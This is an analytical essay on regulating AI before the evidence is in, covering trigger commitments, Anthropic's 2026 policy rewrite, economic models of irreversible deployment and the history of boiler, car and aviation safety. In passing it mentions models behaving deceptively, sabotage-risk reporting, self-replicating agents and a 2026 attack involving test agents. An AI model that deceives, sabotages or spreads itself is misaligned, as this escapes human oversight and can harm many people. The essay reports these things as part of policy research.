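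| Measure | The company tightens security, limits who can use the model and monitors use in real time. It doesn't release the model until these safeguards work. |
| Who decides | An outside evaluator announces the result, and the company must act on it within 14 days. |

The condition concerns what the model can do, although governments ultimately care about the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. To estimate the risk, an evaluator would also need to know how many people might attempt an attack and how well other defences would stop them.

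Even a capability can be hard to measure. Suppose a trial tests whether a model helps volunteers complete a task, and that 10% succeed with the internet alone and 20% succeed with the model as well. With 100 people in each group and the usual threshold for statistical significance, the trial would miss this effect about half the time. With 400 in each group, it would detect the effect about 98% of the time, but it would cost far more and probably take longer.

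The trigger also has to leave time for the response. If a company tests its models every six months and needs four months to build the safeguards, a capability that appears just after one test could go without safeguards for ten months. The company should therefore set the trigger at least ten months of progress below the dangerous level, which is difficult when nobody can predict progress well. Anthropic's first policy included such a safety buffer, but in October 2024 Anthropic said its techniques couldn't support confident predictions about the buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework under which development halts only after a model passes the critical threshold, by which point the dangerous model already exists.

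A legal trigger needs an official to declare that the condition has been met. LawAI (2026) drafts an example of what it calls an automatability trigger. Limits on exporting risky AI models would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that software could reliably identify which models the law covered. The software would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, and its false positive and false negative rates could each be no higher than 1%. People who want regulation would agree to wait, and their opponents would accept a law that takes effect once compliance is cheap.

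A Secretary who opposed the law could block it by never making the finding, which is an acknowledged weakness of the draft. A deadline would help, as would a rule that the law takes effect unless the Secretary gives reasons against it. The trigger also depends on the assumption that AI which can't yet automate compliance is probably less dangerous. That assumption looks doubtful for hacking, where AI has improved faster than in many other fields.

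### Ways to learn from a decision or reverse it

Governments and companies can also limit the damage from mistakes even when they don't know which condition to watch for. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000. A release to 10,000 people would harm about ten and probably reveal the fault, while a release to 100 million people would harm about 100,000. If the fault harms only one user in 100,000, however, the small release has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A month-long trial also shows little about harms that take years to develop.

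A developer can reverse a stage of a release while the model runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019. The gaps between releases gave people time to look for misuse, but OpenAI couldn't have recalled any version it had published.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, which suits rules that depend on a guess about technology. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. A sunset clause is cruder, since legislators must reconsider the whole law. A good law could also expire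 by accident, because a divided Congress might fail to renew even a popular one. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Incident reporting helps officials learn which precautions fail. Near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. After the incidents of summer 2026, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reporting had not been enough. He called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more information about models that companies use internally.

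Reports can mislead if each company decides for itself what counts as an incident. A rising total might mean that AI is causing more harm or that companies have become more honest. Esmer and Ozel (2026) argue in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Consistent figures would also help a government judge whether a new rule had reduced the harm, and repeal it if it hadn't.

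### Ranking risks by urgency

A government with limited staff has to decide where to begin. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, ranks situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

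| | Localised consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response, such as warning people and stopping the harm from spreading | Tests before deployment, with ways to restrict the system or shut it down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and timely adjustment |

The report assigns widespread harms that accumulate slowly to long-term monitoring, on the grounds that they leave a relatively long time to intervene. Officials would track effects on different groups and occupations, then adjust teaching, training and support for people changing jobs. The report recommends caution in researching, developing and using advances that could lead to superintelligence. The ranking is qualitative, with no numerical thresholds, and situations can move between categories as evidence changes.

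Kasirzadeh also thinks AI harms accumulate and amplify one another, and she wants governments to monitor them. But she argues that slow social harms could themselves lead to catastrophe, whereas the World Internet Conference puts slow social harms and catastrophic risks in separate categories. If she is right, the slow harms are more urgent than they look, because they may weaken the institutions that would have to respond.

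The dispute depends on whether there is a long time to intervene. The World Internet Conference describes the harm from slow social risks as currently limited, but that doesn't mean repair will stay easy. When repair gets harder as flaws accumulate, as in the earlier example, a problem can seem to level off for years before it grows, so officials would need to track the speed of repair as well as the amount of harm.

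Monitoring also requires data that many countries don't collect. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them. Until more countries collect this data, governments that choose to monitor slow harms may in effect be ignoring them.

### How much evidence to require

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding, rather than hype, should guide AI policy, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They favour more transparency from companies, protection for outside researchers who test models, and monitoring after release. This approach is attractive because a rule based on a misunderstood risk can be expensive and still leave people unsafe.

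*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demands for more evidence can become a way to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. Harms are also easier to study if they can be readily measured or have happened before. A lack of evidence may therefore show only that nobody had the means to look. The paper argues that the first rules should produce evidence, through measures such as incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

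The two groups agree on much of what governments should do first, but find it harder to agree on what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. In the volunteer trial with 100 people in each group, a government that allowed release whenever the trial found no significant effect would approve the dangerous model about half the time. If the developer instead had to rule out a ten-point increase in success, a completely harmless model would fail about a third of the time. The first rule favours release and the second favours caution, so choosing between them means weighing the harm of holding back a useful product against the harm of helping someone start an epidemic.

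Trigger commitments let governments agree on a standard before anyone knows which company it would hurt. They help only if governments still apply the standard once it becomes expensive.

### Anthropic's change to its own trigger

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite.

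Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now presents its strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and doesn't promise that Anthropic will follow them if other companies don't. The main reason it gives is that one company can't control the total risk. If Anthropic paused while careless rivals continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

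Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that a pause would be so costly that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks as a precaution. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. The change may have been an honest correction to a badly designed trigger, but it came just as the company was approaching the old threshold.

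Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead and has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model. The other is when all competitors near that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic hasn't matched them. If one such competitor lacks strong safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead, the policy doesn't require a delay. Anthropic later clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

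The old pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version also allowed this if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post, notes that the company could always revise the policy but concedes that readers could easily have thought it more binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

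Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic's policy change but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcome its new public risk reports, due every three to six months, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar reports.

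If open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, a leading company that paused alone for six months could fall behind models that anyone can download. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back. Company policies have a better record on measures that put the company at less of a disadvantage. Anthropic built demanding protections against chemical and biological misuse under its old policy, and it promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. Company triggers seem able to produce safeguards that one company can sustain alone, but they are a weak way to secure a pause.

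Anthropic also controls the process for changing its promises. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The trust gained more power over outside reviews in April, but the board can still change the policy without the trust's consent. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, though it described several of the changes as minor.

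Companies sometimes revise their thresholds because they have learned something. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded a threshold for AI that could copy itself and adapt without help, after deciding that the capability didn't require the stronger safeguards it had planned. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite lesson from changing standards. It supposes that someone in 2020 would have promised to pause if AI behaved deceptively, and argues that companies should pause now because models have since done so. That promise is imagined with hindsight, and researchers may have good reasons to interpret the behaviour differently today. But a company will announce a higher threshold whether it has learned that the old one was too low or is just no longer willing to keep to it, so someone without a stake in the company needs to examine the reasons.

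A law could bind every competitor and so remove Anthropic's main reason for abandoning the pledge. But governments can also abandon their plans. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule went no further after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A trigger written into a statute would be harder to remove, because Congress would have to pass another law. That would protect a mistaken trigger as well as a good one. A sunset clause would make a mistaken trigger expire unless Congress renewed it, but opponents could then end a good trigger by not renewing it.

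## Whether to act before the evidence is in: what economic models show

Since the 1970s economists have studied whether to make an irreversible commitment before anyone knows its effects. They first asked this about wilderness, later about the climate, and recently about AI. Their models show which assumptions make it better to wait, but they don't measure how dangerous AI is.

In these models, waiting means holding the technology back. In debates about AI policy, it often means that a government delays regulation while companies keep deploying, which in the models counts as having chosen to deploy.

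### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice of whether to develop an area of wild land. A government that waits can still build later, but it can't restore the wilderness once it has built. If people will learn more about the consequences before then, waiting has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Environmental economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

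This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a government that cares only about the average outcome should count it. It can still be too small to justify waiting, because a government that waits gives up the technology's benefits in the meantime.

The argument is strongest for a yes-or-no decision. When a government can choose how much to develop, irreversibility doesn't always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

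Regulation can also be irreversible. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines pollution that builds up in the environment. A government that expects to learn more has a reason to allow less pollution today, in case the damage is permanent. But it also has a reason to spend less on pollution control, because the money can't be recovered if the damage turns out to be slight. Climate models, including one by Urvashi Narain, differ on which reason is stronger. Kolstad's related paper *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

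Some AI regulations have much higher sunk costs than others. A duty to report incidents costs little, and a legislature can repeal it. A ban that leaves finished data centres idle wastes most of what their owners spent.

### A decision over two periods

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fully deploying an AI system brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it also causes harm worth 40 in each period, and everyone learns whether it does at the end of the first period.

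If the government can undo deployment, it loses 30 in the first period in the bad case, then stops. Deploying now is worth

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 − 40) = 10

If it can't undo deployment, the harm continues in the second period:

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (20 − 80) = 4

If it waits for a period and then deploys only if the system is safe, it gets

0.8 × 10 = 8

So the government should deploy at once if it can reverse the decision, and wait if it can't. Someone who ignored what the government would learn by waiting would wrongly deploy now in the irreversible case, because they would value waiting and then deploying in the second period at 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, less than the 4 from deploying now. Knowing the truth before deciding raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8, so the quasi-option value is 6.

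A sunk cost can reverse this answer. Suppose holding the system back requires a licensing agency, at an unrecoverable cost of 5 to the government. Waiting is then worth only 3, so deploying the system is better even if deployment is irreversible.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". The assumption suits some dangers of AI, such as a model helping people make a pathogen, which researchers can test for in a laboratory. But no laboratory test can show what ten years of AI assistants will do to a profession, so the assumption is a poor fit for dangers of that kind. If people learn nothing without deployment, a government that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, and waiting is worth 2, less than irreversible deployment.

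The government might instead run a reversible trial at a tenth of the scale. If the trial reveals the truth, it is worth

0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × (1 − 4) = 8.2

| Can the government undo full deployment? | How people learn | Deploy now | Wait | Small trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | As time passes | 10 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Yes | Only through use | 10 | 2 | 8.2 |
| No | As time passes | 4 | 8 | 8.2 |
| No | Only through use | 4 | 2 | 8.2 |

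The trial is the best choice whenever the government can't undo full deployment. If people learn only through use, the trial is far better than either alternative.

But the trial's value is this high partly because it always reveals whether the system is harmful. If it exposed a harmful system only half the time, and the government deployed fully whenever the trial found nothing, its value would fall to 5.2. If it exposed a harmful system less than 30% of the time, the government would do better to deploy irreversibly at once, because the trial would delay the benefits and catch too little.

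The example also assumes that a tenth of the deployment does a tenth of the harm. This is reasonable for a faulty medical tool, which can hurt only the patients of hospitals that use it, but not for an agent that can spread by itself. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed the problem on a small scale, since OpenAI was only testing the agents involved. If a trial did the full harm of 40 in its one period, the trial would be worth 1, and waiting for evidence from elsewhere would be much better.

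*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) examines whether a company that expects AI to improve should deploy it now, run a pilot or wait. If the company deploys now, it pays a cost it can't recover, and it may benefit from only part of the later progress because it has built its systems around today's models. If it waits, it keeps its choice open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot costs something but lets the company learn before it commits. But the company is uncertain about its profits rather than about harm to others, so a regulator may learn little from a pilot that answers the company's questions.

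### What each position assumes

The case for acting before control is lost depends on the table's lower half, where the government can't undo deployment. Published model weights fit this assumption well. But the case for a pause also depends on people learning during it. According to Amodei, researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023, so a pause then would have been worth close to the 2 in the table.

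Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the upper half. They expect people to learn mainly from use and to withdraw or repair what goes wrong, which makes early deployment worth 10. Their position weakens if firms lose the staff who could do the work without AI, because firms may then be unable to reverse a deployment after ten years that they could have reversed in the first.

People who want to build capacity now can accept either half. They want governments to make deployment easier to undo and trials more informative. If a government's only alternative were to wait for evidence, a reliable way to withdraw the system would raise the value of its best choice from 8 to 10. If a perfect trial were already available, being able to withdraw the system would add only 1.8. Replacing a trial that misses half of all harmful systems with a perfect one would add more, at 3.

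Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis challenges the table's assumption that somebody notices the harm after one period. If nobody does, the government never withdraws the system, and reversible deployment is worth 4, the same as irreversible deployment.

Whether to wait also depends heavily on the probability of harm. When deployment is irreversible and evidence arrives with time, waiting is better than deploying only if the chance of harm is above one in seven, or about 14%. If the chance is 0.2% instead of 20%, deploying at once is worth nearly 20 and waiting nearly 10. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites research in which experts and forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by about the same factor, 100, on the most extreme risks from AI. Two people could therefore agree about how reversible AI is and how fast researchers are learning, and still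 disagree about whether to wait.

### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, and every sector can use it. Nobody knows at first whether it will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, since a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

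Each year without an AI disaster lowers society's estimate of the chance of one, so it is best to adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption usually begins slowly and speeds up later.

In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever occur is 20%, and if there is one, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The damage in each sector is between one and five times what the new technology produces there. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%, and society discounts future income at 4% a year. Their formula gives these results:

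| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the technology that grows faster should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. First, a technology that improves quickly also quickly becomes more damaging. Second, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little, while a permanent loss is enormous. With a 4% discount rate, the present value of permanent net damage is about 71 times its first year's amount if the damage grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%.

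The result is also fragile, because the jump from 71 to 500 comes from a growth rate that nearly equals the discount rate. Its direction depends on damages being large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although some delay may still be worthwhile.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but say that if early use taught people more, experimenting in a few sectors might be better. Adoption could also be faster if regulation prevented misuse directly, which Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to attempt.

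In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use can be profitable for a company but very harmful to everyone else. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always improve on the unregulated outcome by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors. To do this, the government must know roughly which sectors those are, and critics of early rules expect it to misjudge them.

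Actual adoption looks much faster than the path in the table. About 22% of US firms reported using AI in July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements can easily stop, so the figure overstates how far the economy is committed to AI.

### A known chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a choice in which AI might make everyone much richer or kill everyone. The model assumes that the size of the risk is known and that nobody learns anything by waiting, so there is no option value in delay. The decision depends only on whether the extra wealth is worth the risk of extinction.

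In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year of use brings a fixed chance of extinction. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption per person. People should keep using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds this multiple. At a 1% risk the ratio is 10, so they should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. At a 2% risk the ratio is 5, already below six, so they should stop immediately.

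How long people should keep using AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

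The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling when the coefficient is 2. On Jones's figures, a person's wellbeing is 6 units a year today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. That gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary economic growth would eventually bring much of the same gain, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

Jones's other model has a single, immediate risk of extinction, and he calculates the largest risk worth accepting:

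| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Medical progress largely reverses the cautious result. If AI halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, even cautious people should accept an extinction risk of more than one in four. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra income does, because medical progress reduces the risk of death, the same danger that extinction poses.

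Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the maximum acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI brings no medical gains, it makes people less willing to accept the risk. But if AI also lengthens lives, the maximum acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. It is hard to believe that any government should act on that figure. It follows partly from treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would regard extinction as worse.

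Jones also leaves out safety research, although he notes that it might be best to delay AI until research had reduced the risk. Houlden's post *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model. An August 2025 correction to the post reported that its original code had missed some of the best solutions, and that a pause is worthwhile in some cases. Jones returned to safety spending in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), which compares it with US spending during the Covid-19 pandemic.

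### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't later scale back. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

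They find that the regulator should cap how far the company may scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The cap should be the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. This rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows.

If the company reaches the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short, it is probably worried about bad news. A company that likes risk more than society does would hold back only when the case for caution was strong, so society also benefits when it does.

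In the two-period example, the regulator might cap first-period deployment at a tenth of the full level. It would then remove the cap if the system proved safe and allow no further growth if it didn't. Because the company can't scale back, a harmful trial would continue in the second period, which lowers the trial's value from 8.2 to 7.6. That is still far better than full deployment, which is worth 4. But if the evidence would arrive even without a trial, the regulator should set the first cap at zero, which is worth 8.

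Amodei has discussed simpler, fixed waits of 14 to 90 days between generations of models. These would delay a company by the same number of days whether the latest evidence was alarming or reassuring. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper, which considers learning only from use, proposed a fixed fee for risky research together with a strict quota on experiments.

Their cap also bears on the problem of broken promises. In their model, of all the rules with the same worst-case guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace later. Anthropic's pledge to pause lacked this property, since the company came to think that keeping it would do more harm than good. However, the regulator in the model always wants what is best for society. A new government with different aims, or one under industry pressure, could still abolish the cap.

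Koh and Sanguanmoo say that, with hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause in AI development looks premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by scaling them up. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A good outcome is also weak evidence that taking a risk was wise. In the two-period example, irreversible deployment turns out well 80% of the time, even when waiting would have been the better choice.

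### Rivals, evasion and unnoticed harm

In all these models of public policy, one government or one imagined planner decides for everyone. Suppose instead that a rival country deploys the system irreversibly whatever the first country does, and that any harm crosses the border in full. The first country then faces an expected harm of 16 over two periods whether or not it deploys. It gets 20 − 16 = 4 if it also deploys now and 10 − 16 = −6 if it waits, because waiting gives up one period's benefits without reducing the harm. If both countries agreed to wait, each could get 8 again. The models therefore support coordinated delay much more strongly than delay by one country, unless the harm stays mostly in the country that deploys the system.

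They also assume that companies obey. Jones explicitly sets aside the question of how anyone could stop AI, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the speed limit and how to enforce it. Some evasion may be tolerable if harm grows in proportion to use, since a few firms that secretly use a biased hiring tool can do only limited damage. But if a model can help someone start an epidemic, a single hidden copy could be enough to cause one. Secret use also carries the danger of a trial without giving the regulator any information.

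Unnoticed harm is probably the most serious omission for risks that accumulate. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society grows more confident with every year that passes without a disaster, because it would notice one. If half of all possible disasters would go unnoticed, the chance that the technology is harmful would be 12.4% after 40 years without a noticed disaster, not 3.3%. About three quarters of that 12.4% would be the chance that a disaster had already begun.

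## Technologies that were made safer step by step

In the economic models, learning helps only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to its cause. With steamboat boilers, cars and airliners, people eventually did both, and travel became far safer. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on the history of cars when they argue that institutions can adapt to AI. The record partly supports them, but adaptation took decades, and a great many people died in the meantime.

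### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats opened up the Mississippi and its tributaries in the early nineteenth century, but their boilers often exploded. Crews kept making steam at the dock so that the boat could leave quickly, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. As the water level fell, the fire heated metal that water no longer covered and weakened it.

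The men who ran the boilers didn't understand this. One popular theory was that water inside the boiler turned into hydrogen, which then exploded. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory. The institute published the report in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

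Several states passed boiler inspection laws, starting with Alabama in 1826, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls them virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state. Congress passed a federal law in July 1838, three months after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. It required owners to get an inspection twice a year but set no standard for passing. Inspectors' only income was the $5 that owners paid them for each inspection. Merely looking at a boiler also revealed very little.

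In 1852 Congress created a federal inspection service for passenger boats. Its inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack during the test without exploding. The inspectors also licensed engineers, and every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew couldn't tamper with the valve.

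Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimate explosions, deaths and distance travelled on these rivers. Their figures give the following totals for seven-year periods before and after each law (a person-mile is one person carried one mile):

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
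| 1831–37 | 49 | 453 | 20 | 189 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–59 | 41 | 467 | 2 | 26 |

Deaths per mile fell by about 60% after the weak 1838 law, but boilers were already getting safer as builders and crews gained experience. Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the law once they allowed for that trend. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the law with the decline.

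They did find a significant effect for the 1852 law. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but there were 47. Some of the credit may belong to a new kind of pump that kept running while the boat was docked, which spread in the years just before the law. But the statistical model showed no significant break in 1848 or 1850, when the pumps might have started to have an effect.

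Steamboat boilers improved between 1846 and 1852, and explosions per mile fell. Deaths per mile still rose, because each explosion killed an average of about 12 people instead of seven, probably because boats had become larger and more crowded.

Supporters of the 1852 steamboat law were quick to call it a success. In a letter to Scientific American (*The New Steamboat Law*), one of them wrote that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months. By 1859 explosions were again killing more than 130 people a year, although far more people were travelling.

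Congress first considered a bill on boiler explosions in 1824 but didn't pass a law that worked until 1852. Roughly 2,500 people died in explosions on these rivers between 1825 and 1852.

### Cars

Whether American roads became safer in the twentieth century depends on whether one counts deaths or deaths per mile. These figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026):

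| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 85 | 17,870 | 21.0 |
| 1937 | 270 | 37,819 | 14.0 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.2 |

The federal series starts in 1900, but nobody estimated the distance driven until 1923, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. The mileage figures for earlier years were presumably reconstructed later.

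Between 1923 and 1972, deaths per mile driven fell nearly fivefold, while the number of people killed each year tripled. The rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to make a trip, and it shows how well engineers, road builders and drivers were learning. A government that wants to know whether cars are doing less harm needs the total number of deaths, which falls only if the rate falls faster than driving grows.

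From 1923 to 1966, deaths per mile driven fell by about 3.1% a year, but driving grew by 5.7%. From 1972 to 2024, deaths per mile fell a little more slowly, by 2.5% a year, but driving grew by only 1.9%. So yearly deaths came down because driving grew more slowly, not because safety improved faster. Total harm from any technology that is spreading quickly can likewise rise even as each use becomes safer. If the use of an AI system doubled every year, the harm per use would have to halve every year to keep the total steady.

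In September 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. Yearly road deaths had risen by 40% in five years, and deaths per 100 million miles driven had risen from 4.9 to 5.5. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) had persuaded many people to blame the design of cars as well as bad driving. From 1968 new cars needed seat belts and steering columns that collapsed in a crash instead of impaling the driver.

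By 1973 the rate had fallen by 24%. The law probably caused part of the fall, but new motorways and state safety programmes also helped, and national totals can't separate these causes. In 1974, after a fuel shortage reduced driving and led to a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, about 9,000 fewer people died than in 1973. The new standards took years to reach everyone because people kept driving their old cars. Many people also didn't wear the seat belts they had, and no state required drivers to wear them until New York did in 1984.

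Progress has sometimes reversed. The rate fell to its lowest point, 1.08, in 2014, then rose to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again.

If the 1966 death rate per mile driven still applied, about 181,000 people would have died on American roads in 2024, more than four times the actual number. That is a major improvement, but about 1.49 million people had died by the end of 1965, before the federal government could set safety standards for cars, and another 2.56 million have died since.

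### Airliners

Commercial aviation is the strongest case for gradual adaptation. In 1959, at the start of the jet age, airliners had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures. Werfelman, in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, reports that the figure was below five ten years later. The rate has kept falling since, and the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the number of fatal accidents also fell by about half from one decade to the next, while departures rose by 22%.

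Accident investigation is a large part of why flying became safer. Under international rules, its purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In 1954, two British Comet airliners broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Airlines stopped flying the Comet, and researchers put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. The cause was fatigue, damage that builds up as a part is repeatedly stressed. Designers could then allow for it in later aircraft.

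Certification lets regulators apply what investigators learn to every similar aircraft. A regulator must approve a design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can later order repairs to every aircraft of that type or ground them all. Airlines also learn from near misses through confidential reports, which let pilots admit mistakes that hurt nobody.

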